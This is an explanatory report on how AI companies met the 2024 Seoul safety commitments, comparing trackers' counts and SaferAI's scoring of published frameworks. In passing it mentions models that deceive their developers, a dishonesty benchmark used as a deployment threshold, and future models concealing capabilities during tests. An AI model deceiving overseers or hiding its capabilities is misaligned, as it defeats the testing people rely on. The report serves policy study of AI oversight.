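# Did AI companies keep their summit safety promises? The verdicts at the Paris and Delhi summits

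## What the companies promised at Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are voluntary promises by AI companies about severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies agreed to the Seoul commitments at first, and four more joined in February 2025. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will find, measure and limit these risks.

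The Seoul summit was the second in a series. The first brought about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society to Bletchley Park in England on 1–2 November 2023 (UK government, *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park*, 2023). France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, with a broader agenda than the first two (Council of the EU, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). India hosted the fourth, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi on 16–21 February 2026 (NeGD, *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, Indian government page).

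### What a safety framework is

Frontier AI safety policies were still new in May 2024. METR, a research nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it out that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Companies use different names for these policies. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework.

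The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, defines a framework by three things that a developer specifies before it builds a model: thresholds, safety tests and mitigations. A threshold is a level of capability or risk. If tests show that a model has reached it, the company must apply mitigations, which are safeguards such as protecting the model's files from theft or blocking dangerous requests. If the mitigations fall short, the company must stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such rules "if-then commitments".

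For example, in the version of OpenAI's framework that METR reviewed in December 2025, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biological risk if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then holds back release until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. The "Critical" threshold covers, among other things, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. At that level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

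*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that a company that states no risk limit in advance defines acceptable risk implicitly, through the mitigations it chooses. Outsiders then have little to examine. A stated limit also lets them see when the company later loosens its standards.

### Who signed

Nine of the original sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), by the law firm Freshfields, called the presence of both American and Chinese companies particularly significant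 because the two countries approach technology regulation so differently.

UK officials added more organisations to the government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, according to its update log. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The commitments set no separate deadline for companies that joined late, so on a literal reading these four had to comply by the Paris summit, which opened three days later. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had just contributed to a fall in NVIDIA's share price, is not among the original or added signatories.

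### The eight undertakings

AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is little more than two pages long. It opens with a promise to publish a framework, followed by eight numbered commitments grouped under three "outcomes". The outcomes are that companies identify, assess and manage risks (I–V), are accountable (VI), and are appropriately transparent to outsiders (VII–VIII).

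| | What each company undertakes | Date | Words that leave room |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment | None | Before and during training "as appropriate"; outside test results "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain them and check whether a model has breached them | Paris, in the framework | "unless adequately mitigated"; government input "as appropriate" |
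| III | State how it will choose and apply mitigations | Paris, in the framework | No qualifier, but no minimum standard either |
| IV | State what it will do when a model meets a threshold; do not develop or deploy if risk cannot be kept below it | Paris, in the framework | "only if they assess"; "In the extreme" |
| V | Keep investing in its ability to do all this | None | Further mitigations "as needed" |
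| VI | Adhere to I–V and assign internal roles and resources | None | "sufficient resources" |
| VII | Be publicly transparent about I–VI and share more with trusted actors | None | "except insofar as"; "as appropriate" |
| VIII | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks, the framework and adherence to it | None of its own | "how, if at all" |

Under Undertaking II, a company must explain how it arrived at each threshold and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. It may base the threshold on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, but a note at the end of the text adds the condition that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." A company that wrote only that it would not tolerate severe harm would not meet that condition.

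The companies had to set these thresholds before governments had set any. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk only on 22 May, the day after the companies signed, with proposals to follow in time for the Paris summit.

Undertaking IV contains the promise that attracted the most attention, to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations cannot keep its risk below the threshold. At the close of the summit, Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, described these as thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models". The promise also covers development, which matters because a company can run a dangerous model internally without ever releasing it. But the company itself chooses the threshold, tests the model and decides whether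 the remaining risk is low enough. A company that set high thresholds, or judged its own safeguards generously, could keep the promise without ever halting development or deployment.

The commitments on outside testing are weaker than they first appear. Under undertaking I, companies "should consider" results from independent evaluators as appropriate, which does not oblige them to invite any. Six months earlier, at Bletchley Park, the companies taking part had agreed to support independent testing of their next models. A separate list of current best practices in the Seoul text is firmer, though it sets no dates. In it, signatories commit to internal and external red-teaming, which means having people attack a model to find its dangerous behaviour. They also commit to publicly reporting a model's capabilities, limits and inappropriate uses, protecting unreleased model files, rewarding outsiders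 who find flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

Undertaking VI covers only accountability inside the company. Undertakings VII and VIII cover accountability to outsiders, and their qualifications are the widest. Under VII, a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company itself does the weighing. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as its home government, as appropriate. Undertaking VIII is weaker still. A company has only to explain how, "if at all", it involves outsiders in its risk assessments, so one that involves none can comply by saying so.

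The commitments also apply only to frontier AI, which the text defines as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so a signatory whose models trail the leaders could argue that it has no frontier model to assess. That argument is hard to reconcile with the opening paragraph, where every listed organisation undertakes to publish a framework, but nothing in the text settles the question.

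### What was due in Paris

The text has a single deadline. Companies were to demonstrate how they had met the commitments "by publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the summit in France. On a lenient reading, any document with the right title, published on time, would be enough. The UK government's press release that day, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, supports a stricter reading. In it, ministers expected each framework to cover how the company will measure risks, when it would consider them intolerable and what it will do to stay below that point. So companies had to fulfil undertakings II, III and IV in writing by 10 February 2025, and describe their method for the risk assessments in I. The assessments, the investment, the internal accountability and the transparency are continuing duties with no deadline. It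 is unclear whether the deadline covers undertaking VIII, since an explanation of outsiders' role would fit naturally in a framework but does not appear in the government's summary.

The count depends on how strictly one reads the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, found that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of their promises. METR, which lists frameworks without endorsing their substance, counted twelve companies that had a framework in December 2025.

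The text also allows companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" because the science is young, provided that they are open about the changes and give their reasons in public updates. A company can therefore revise a threshold without breaking its word, but silently dropping one would break it.

### Who was to judge

The text of the commitments does not assign anyone to check whether companies keep them. The two governments that announced the commitments did not take on that task, and there is no penalty for a company that misses the deadline or ignores its own framework. The text mentions home governments only as possible advisers, evaluators and recipients of information.

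Several people who welcomed the commitments expected firmer measures to follow. Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who led the summits' scientific report, praised the promise to halt dangerous models but said regulation would obviously have to accompany it. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, saw the commitments as a foundation for domestic regulation. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments themselves to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

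That last mechanism requires someone to judge the companies. The main trackers (outside groups that check or grade them) are The Midas Project, METR, the French nonprofit SaferAI, the website AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes the AI Safety Index. They do not all measure the same thing, but their assessments can be reduced to five questions, each with some basis in the Seoul text.

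1. Was a framework published? This is the one promise with a date, and the easiest to check.
2. Is it specific? Undertakings II to IV call for thresholds that someone could actually test, and for explicit procedures once a model reaches them.
3. Are results disclosed? A framework describes what a company intends to do. Undertaking VII and the best-practice list also call for public information about what it did and what its models can do.
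4. Can outsiders check? That could mean a third-party evaluation, in which people outside the company test a model or its safeguards, or an external audit of whether the company follows its own framework. The Seoul text encourages the first and, for the second, asks only for an explanation of whether and how outsiders are involved.
5. Has the promise lasted? Since companies may revise their frameworks, the test is whether they explained the changes publicly, and whether the commitment not to develop or deploy a model above the threshold survived them.

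## Which companies published a framework

The two best-known counts of published frameworks seem to conflict because they cover different groups of companies and use different standards. On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project announced ten failures among sixteen companies, but it required more from a company than a published document. METR first reported its count of twelve published frameworks the next month.

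### The Seoul Commitment Tracker

The Midas Project published its findings in an online report card called the Seoul Commitment Tracker. The group's executive director, Tyler Johnston, announced the tracker on 10 February 2025, the day the frameworks were due. It covers only the sixteen original signatories. The Midas Project divided the Seoul promise into five components and checked whether each company had publicly fulfilled them. It gave each company one of three verdicts and a separate letter grade.

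*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, lists six companies as having fully met the commitments, four as having partly met them and six as having fallen short. The Midas Project's headline figure of ten failures combines the four partial cases with the six that fell short. Anyone who saw only that figure could easily have concluded that ten companies had published nothing.

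The grades were harsher than the verdicts. Anthropic received the highest, a B-, and six companies received an F. Six companies had fulfilled every component, so a company could evidently do everything on the list and still get a mediocre grade. The Midas Project's main complaint was about thresholds, which it found vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others with addressing serious risks by name, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that deceive their developers.

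Johnston called the grades one opinionated view and asked readers not to take them too seriously. The grades reflect the quality of the commitments as written and, where any evidence existed, how well the company had carried them out. In February 2025 there was probably little evidence of that for the newest frameworks, since some had been released only that week. The verdicts are easier to check than the grades because anyone can compare a document with a list of components, although it takes judgement to decide whether a vague sentence fulfils a component.

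Johnston thought both compliance and quality were much worse than hoped. Johnston saw little of the urgency or rigour expected from a "race to the top", in which, some supporters of safety frameworks believe, companies will compete on safety to attract staff and win public trust. Other supporters see frameworks as trials for future regulation, with companies testing different practices so that lawmakers can adopt the best, but Johnston thought the policies differed mainly in how vague they were. This was one campaigner's impression on the day of the deadline, but it fits the grades, since even companies that had fulfilled every component got no higher than a B-.

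### METR's list

METR counted twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework by March 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It named the same twelve in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list that links to each document, names six of the other eight as having published no framework and treats IBM and Samsung separately.

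| METR's classification, December 2025 | Original sixteen | Added February 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (10) | Magic, NVIDIA (2) | 12 |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung (2) | None | 2 |
| No framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI (4) | 01.AI, MiniMax (2) | 6 |

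METR and The Midas Project probably agreed on which companies had published a framework but disagreed on how much a framework had to contain. METR listed twelve companies with frameworks, including Magic and NVIDIA, which The Midas Project did not grade because they were not original signatories. The remaining ten equal the number of companies that received full (six) or partial (four) credit from The Midas Project. METR's list leaves six original signatories without a framework, including IBM and Samsung, and The Midas Project also found that six had fallen short. These matching totals do not prove that the companies were the same, but for them to differ, The Midas Project would have to have given partial credit to a company without a framework on METR's list and none to a company with one.

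METR's March 2025 comparison includes three elements that match what was due in Paris: capability thresholds, conditions for halting deployment and conditions for halting development. Of the ten original signatories with frameworks, six had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon lacked conditions for halting development, Naver lacked both those and capability thresholds, xAI lacked conditions for halting either deployment or development, and Cohere lacked all three elements.

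That is also a split of six and four, but the companies must be divided differently, because The Midas Project named Meta among those that had not fulfilled every component. METR recorded only whether an element appeared in the text, while The Midas Project judged whether the text delivered what the company had promised.

Most later counts draw on those by METR and The Midas Project. ITU repeated The Midas Project's figures. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the twenty signatories did not keep their promise to publish, but that number is METR's count of twelve subtracted from twenty. Stelling and colleagues, who scored the frameworks' content in December 2025, also found twelve to assess.

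Most of the growth came before or around the deadline. In August 2024 METR compared the policies of three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2025 it had twelve to compare, and in December it still had twelve. The remaining signatories could have answered most of the criticism by publishing late, but METR added none of them. The companies that already had frameworks kept working on them, and by December OpenAI was on its second version and Google DeepMind on its third. A fixed date seems to have helped get frameworks published, but once it had passed, the trackers' criticism was apparently not enough to get the remaining signatories to publish.

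American companies were also much more likely to publish a framework. Nine of the eleven American signatories had one on METR's list; IBM and Inflection AI did not. Only three of the nine signatories from other countries had one: Cohere, G42 and Naver.

### Documents that only partly count

METR's total of twelve depends on a few decisions about what counts as a published framework. The most generous was to include xAI, which had only a draft at the deadline. METR labelled it a draft in March 2025 but still counted it. The copy METR linked to is dated 20 February, ten days after the deadline. The draft described thresholds and procedures that "could be used" to make xAI's systems safer, which commits the company to very little.

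xAI's final version carries the date 20 August 2025 in the reference list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than six months after the deadline. METR then dropped the draft label and credited xAI with a condition for halting deployment, which it had not found in the draft. It no longer credited the company with a timetable for testing, which it had found there. The final text is still tentative, with thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". On a lenient reading xAI met the deadline, because a draft on a public website is a published document. The stricter reading is more convincing: a company that calls its policy a draft has not yet adopted it, so xAI published late.

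In March 2025, METR mentioned IBM's "AI safety and governance framework" in a footnote as a similar document published in response to the Seoul commitments. By December, METR was describing it as a summary of IBM's existing governance practices and stating that IBM had not published a framework for severe risks. The exclusion seems right, since a description of how a company already governs its AI is not a framework for severe risks, even if it is titled a framework.

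Samsung has a better claim to having published a framework. METR describes Samsung's document as an on-device AI safety framework, meaning it covers models that run on phones and other products rather than in data centres. Such models are generally much smaller than the frontier models the commitments are about. Samsung could argue that it wrote a framework for the AI it actually makes, but like every signatory, it had promised one for severe risks. METR reasonably left Samsung out of the twelve without listing it among the companies that had published nothing.

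These decisions change the total by only a few companies. Counting both IBM and Samsung would raise it to fourteen of twenty, and leaving out xAI until August 2025 would lower the March figure to eleven. On any of these counts, a majority of signatories published something, and at least six published nothing that METR would list.

Meta and Google both published on time and under the right title, but Johnston thought that some of their clauses withdrew much of what they had promised. Meta limited its protections against theft of its models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Johnston took this to mean that Meta would act when doing so served its interests, which is true of any company without a policy. Google wrote that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. Johnston welcomed both texts as public statements of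 intention that might help lawmakers later, but did not accept them as commitments. Johnston also found nothing in the Seoul text that let a company abandon its promises for commercial reasons or because competitors were doing worse.

Google defended its clause by arguing that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry applies them, since securing one dangerous model has limited benefit if a rival releases an equally dangerous one without protection. That is a fair point about the effect of safeguards, but the promise to halt that Google made in Seoul had no exception for what rivals do.

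Meta's clause is easier to reconcile with the text. The commitments set no minimum standard for mitigations, so a company that writes "commercially practicable" has, strictly speaking, explained how it will choose them. Companies with either clause have still published a framework, but the clauses make it harder to say later that a company has broken its word, and being able to say so was much of the reason for asking companies to publish. Anthropic had marked some of its planned safeguards as anticipated and non-binding, and Johnston would have settled for other companies doing the same where that was what they meant.

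### The Chinese signatories

None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025. Only Zhipu, then third by market share among Chinese companies selling language models to businesses, had signed in Seoul. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, the people who drew up the commitments had approached Chinese companies before the summit because they thought an agreement without the second most important country in frontier AI would be of limited use. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only three days before the deadline, which is a fair excuse for missing it but a weak one for still having no framework ten months later. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes global compliance with the Seoul commitments as "patchy" and also finds that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled them.

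In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed a set of domestic safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to Zhang and colleagues, the companies pledged to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards and fix weaknesses promptly. A revised version in July 2025 added a promise to look harder at the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Five new companies signed it, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

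Chinese law also goes beyond the Seoul commitments by requiring providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. But Zhang and colleagues point out that Chinese rules deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems and much less with catastrophic risk. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has examined one severe risk directly. In a November 2025 report, it evaluated fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two high-risk, partly because of how often people without expertise could use them to produce complete attack code.

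Under these arrangements, a Chinese company without a framework may still be testing its models, and officials may know a good deal about the results. But the arrangements do not replace the public thresholds that Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised in the Seoul commitments. Little information has reached the public by other routes either. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of any risk evaluations.

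The closest Chinese equivalent to a Seoul framework came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute that never signed the Seoul commitments. In July 2025 it worked with Concordia AI to publish a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that other developers could adopt. The framework has "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for stronger protection and oversight, and "red lines", which mark unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line concerns models that make harmful biological agents easier to obtain, and the framework names tests for measuring that ability. The three Chinese signatories could have copied or adapted this detailed framework, but none had published a version of its own by December.

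Of the eight signatories without a framework on METR's list, five are from outside China: two from the United States and one each from France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. None of the three Chinese signatories has a framework, but three companies are too few to say much about why.

### Late publication in 2026

At the end of 2025, Zhipu (now Z.ai) looked the most likely to publish a framework among the signatories that had not yet done so. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reports that the company had said it was developing a plan for existential risk. But the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still lists both Z.ai and Mistral as signatories that have not published a framework.

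The index covers nine companies, including only two of the eight missing signatories, Z.ai and Mistral. For the other six (01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute), the count that Zhang and colleagues repeated in June 2026 dates from December 2025. Any of these six may have published a framework since then, but neither source records one.

A new framework would be hard to credit to the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. All five already had a framework on METR's list.

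Mistral has since signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which commits providers of the most capable models to establish a "Safety and Security Framework" before putting them on the market. Mistral may have a framework, or be writing one, that the public has not seen. An unpublished framework would matter for safety, but it would not keep the Seoul promise to publish one. The index's reviewers gave Mistral the lowest overall score of the nine companies and criticised its leaders for playing down frontier risks.

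Z.ai has no framework, but that is poor evidence that it does not care about severe risks. The same reviewers scored it above xAI overall, although xAI has a framework. Z.ai's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for it. The institute found no signature from the leadership of the other eight companies.

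In August 2026 Z.ai also announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the model's weights, the files that let anyone run it, for two weeks. A safety framework might have required such a delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards. The company planned to give selected partners early access and to restrict the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. One observer they quoted believed that no Chinese lab had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

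Z.ai was assessing a dangerous ability and applying mitigations before release, as the Seoul commitments intended. But without a published framework, outsiders had no stated threshold for judging whether its planned two-week wait was long enough, or whether it would have cancelled the release if the tests had gone badly.

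## How specific the published frameworks are

A framework commits a company to something if an outsider could use it to predict what the company will do and later check whether the company did it. A framework that promises only strong precautions for dangerous models fails both tests, because almost anything the company did would fit.

xAI's framework contains two unusually specific rules, which METR quotes in its comparison of frameworks. xAI will deploy a system only if the system answers fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and only if it is dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. Anyone able to run MASK on the released model could check the second rule. The first is harder to check because xAI built the question set internally, with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. A specific rule can also be a lax one: a model that was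 dishonest in 49% of the MASK cases would still pass.

### What the frameworks contain

METR published the latest version of its comparison on 9 December 2025. It looked for nine elements in each of the twelve frameworks.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies whose framework lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Protection of model weights from theft | 11 | Naver |
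| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | None |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Testing that draws out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 | None |

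The least common element is the promise to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. Otherwise, a test can badly underestimate what the model can do. A model that refuses to discuss weapons may look harmless until somebody finds a way around the refusals. For this reason, OpenAI, for example, tests a version that rarely refuses.

Six frameworks contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But METR counts an element as present even when a framework says little about it. For example, it credits NVIDIA with a condition for halting development based on a sentence about mechanisms to pause "when necessary", which doesn't specify when that would be.

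Magic gets the same credit for a much firmer promise. If its models exceed 50% accuracy on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench before it has adequate tests for dangerous capabilities, the company has promised to halt further development until the tests are ready. An outsider who knew the benchmark score and the state of the tests could tell whether Magic had kept this promise.

### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

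Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI tried to measure such differences by scoring each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria. For each score, they published the passages they relied on, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers how a company decides which dangers to look for. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk it will accept and the thresholds it sets as a result. Risk treatment covers the safeguards and the checks on whether they work. Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and what the company tells outsiders.

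An ideal framework would connect these parts so that outsiders could follow the reasoning before the dangerous model existed. The company would first set a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. The study's example is a chance of less than 1% per year of causing more than $500 million in economic damage. From this the company would work out which test results would mean that a model might exceed the limit, and how well its safeguards would then have to perform, perhaps measured as the share of attacks that get past them. It would name the safeguards in advance, give evidence that they could reach that level, and pause if they fell short.

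The scorers gave each framework a mark of 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A framework got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 25% for a partial treatment with little detail, 50% for adequate information with important gaps, and 100% only for meeting the highest possible standard. The scorers then combined the marks, weighting each criterion by how important they judged it to be. On a few criteria, a company could earn full marks in more than one way, for example by using rigorous outside testing instead of doing its own.

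One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the scores and the reasoning, and the team revised them until little disagreement remained. This process probably made the scoring consistent across companies. It does not show how much two people would differ if they scored the same framework independently, because reviewers who have already seen a score and the reasoning behind it are more likely to agree with it.

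The benchmark is open to challenge. Its criteria come from a 2025 paper by Siméon Campos and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the scoring study. The criteria adapt practices from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, which had decades of accidents and measurements to learn from. AI companies have no comparable record for estimating the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic, so it may seem unfair to mark them down for not giving an estimate.

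Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They reply that AI companies may have less opportunity to learn from accidents, because some harms could be irreversible and dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. They add that future models might conceal their capabilities during tests. This reply is more convincing for some criteria than for others. A company can set up a risk committee without any scientific advance, but it can't produce a reliable estimate of catastrophic risk just by deciding to. Stelling and colleagues draw a similar distinction, suggesting that companies may need to adopt existing practices to improve governance but develop new methods to improve risk analysis.

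Another objection is that the study scores only published frameworks. SaferAI's earlier ratings also gave credit for model cards and research papers. Under the new method, a company gets no credit for good practices that it describes elsewhere or not at all. The study argues that companies publish very different amounts, so counting everything would favour the larger ones. It also argues that a model card describes what a company did once, whereas a framework sets out what it will keep doing. It sees little reason for companies to keep plans private if they are not sensitive, but accepts that a company's actual practice may be better or worse than its framework.

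That seriously limits what the scores can show about safety, but it matters less for judging the Seoul promise, which was about what the framework itself would contain.

### The scores

SaferAI released the first version of the study on 1 December 2025, and only that version was available before the Delhi summit. The revised version dates from March 2026. The table gives each framework's total score from both versions, next to the number of METR's nine elements that the framework contains.

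| Company | METR's elements, December 2025 | Score in first version | Score in revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 25% | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 19% | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% | 18% |
| xAI | 6 | 17% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 5 | 16% | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% | 10% |
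| Cohere | 4 | 8% | 8% |

The median score was 18.5% in the first version and 18% in the revised one, and no company's total changed by more than a point. Frameworks with more of METR's elements generally scored higher, but even the six that contain all nine scored only 18% to 34%.

Individual marks changed much more than the totals. Meta's mark for its policy on pausing when safeguards fall short dropped from 75% to 50%, while OpenAI's rose from 25% to 50%. Neither company is listed as having updated its framework during the analysis, so the scorers had apparently changed their minds about the same text. Any single mark could easily be a step too high or too low. Such errors mostly cancel out across 65 criteria, which makes the totals more trustworthy than individual marks. The one-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to be meaningful, but the gap between either of them and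 Cohere is far too large to be the result of scoring errors.

Readers of the first version should also rely on its table rather than its prose, which contradicts the table in places. For instance, Microsoft scores 42% for governance in the prose, but in the table that score belongs to G42 and Microsoft has 27%.

G42's third place calls for further caution because SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses in a footnote. The scorers may have been generous to a text their own organisation had worked on, or the framework may have scored well because people who shared SaferAI's idea of good risk management helped draft it. The main protection against bias is that the scorers published their evidence and reasoning, so others can check each score. G42's total was only 24%, and the revision lowered its governance score from 42% to 38%. Still, a scorer from outside SaferAI would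 have made G42's lead over Meta and Google DeepMind more convincing.

### What companies could already have written

To estimate how much better a company could do at this stage, Stelling and colleagues calculated a "peer ceiling". They took the highest mark any company had received on each criterion and combined these marks using the usual weights. This is the score a company would get if it copied the best available practice on every criterion.

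For example, the study grades risk culture on three equally weighted criteria. The highest marks any company received were 50% for leaders' stated commitment to managing risk, 75% for making risk awareness part of daily work and 90% for protecting staff who raise concerns, which average 72%. Anthropic had the highest overall score for risk culture, but it received 63% rather than 72% because NVIDIA had the best mark for daily work.

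Over all 65 criteria, the revised version puts the ceiling at 54%, three times the median.

| Dimension, revised version | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

The first version put the overall ceiling at 52%. The rise does not mean that frameworks improved between versions. For risk analysis, the first version's table gave a ceiling of 30%, which was just Meta's score, although that version's own marks and weights produce 39%, the figure in the revised version. The ceiling for governance fell from 78% to 75%.

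The ceiling probably somewhat overestimates what one company could put in writing and then carry out. Sixteen of the 65 best marks came from outside the five companies the paper treats as leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI). The paper acknowledges that companies with less capable models may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they are under less pressure to act on them. Taking the highest of twelve marks each time also favours any that the scorers gave too generously. But the gap between 18% and 54% is wide enough that it would remain even after a substantial correction, and it weakens the argument that scores are low only because the field is immature.

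Specific promises also seem easiest to make about preventing the theft of models, where the ceiling is 74%, compared with 40% for safeguards against the misuse of deployed models. Amazon accounts for most of the 74%. Its framework describes isolated networks, the encryption standards it applies to model data, and the hardware keys engineers need for access. Cybersecurity specialists worked out such measures long before frontier AI, but nobody has an equally settled method for stopping a model from helping a determined criminal.

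### Why an element can be present and still score low

Google DeepMind's framework shows how METR and SaferAI could read the same clause so differently. It recommends a security level for each capability threshold. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, the company treats the risk of further development or deployment as acceptable if, for example, it has applied suitable safeguards and the recommended security, "or we otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". The company might judge its security adequate because others apply the same level to similar models, or because it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

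METR reasonably counts this passage as a condition for halting both deployment and development, because it implies that a model with unacceptable risk will not go ahead. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 10% for its policy on pausing. If a model reached the threshold and the company had not achieved the recommended security, an outsider could not predict a pause, because the company might judge a lower level adequate. If the company carried on, an outsider would also struggle to show that it had broken its promise, because the company's own judgement satisfies the clause. The words "for example" also leave room for continuing on grounds that the framework does not list.

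Commitments with firmer wording can still lack detail. G42 says it must pause development of a model if it cannot achieve the necessary security level, and Microsoft says it will pause if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk. Each received 25% on this criterion. For full marks, a company would also have to explain how it would pause before the risk became unacceptable and how it would withdraw a model already in use. Microsoft's promise also depends on what the company regards as sufficient. No framework scored above 50% on this criterion in the revised version.

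In other cases METR and SaferAI assessed different things. METR credited Amazon, Meta and OpenAI with setting out the timing and frequency of their tests, but SaferAI gave all three 0% for frequency. The companies say at which stage of development or deployment they will test a model. SaferAI wanted them to repeat the tests at regular intervals and as training used more computing power, because people often find ways to improve a model's capabilities after its release.

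Anthropic received 100% on this point. After a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or six months' worth of improvements in getting the most out of a model, its framework called for the company to at least reconsider whether full testing was necessary. Naver came second to last overall but received 90% for aiming to test every three months, or sooner if performance had increased sixfold. A framework that is weak overall can still contain a promise that outsiders could easily check.

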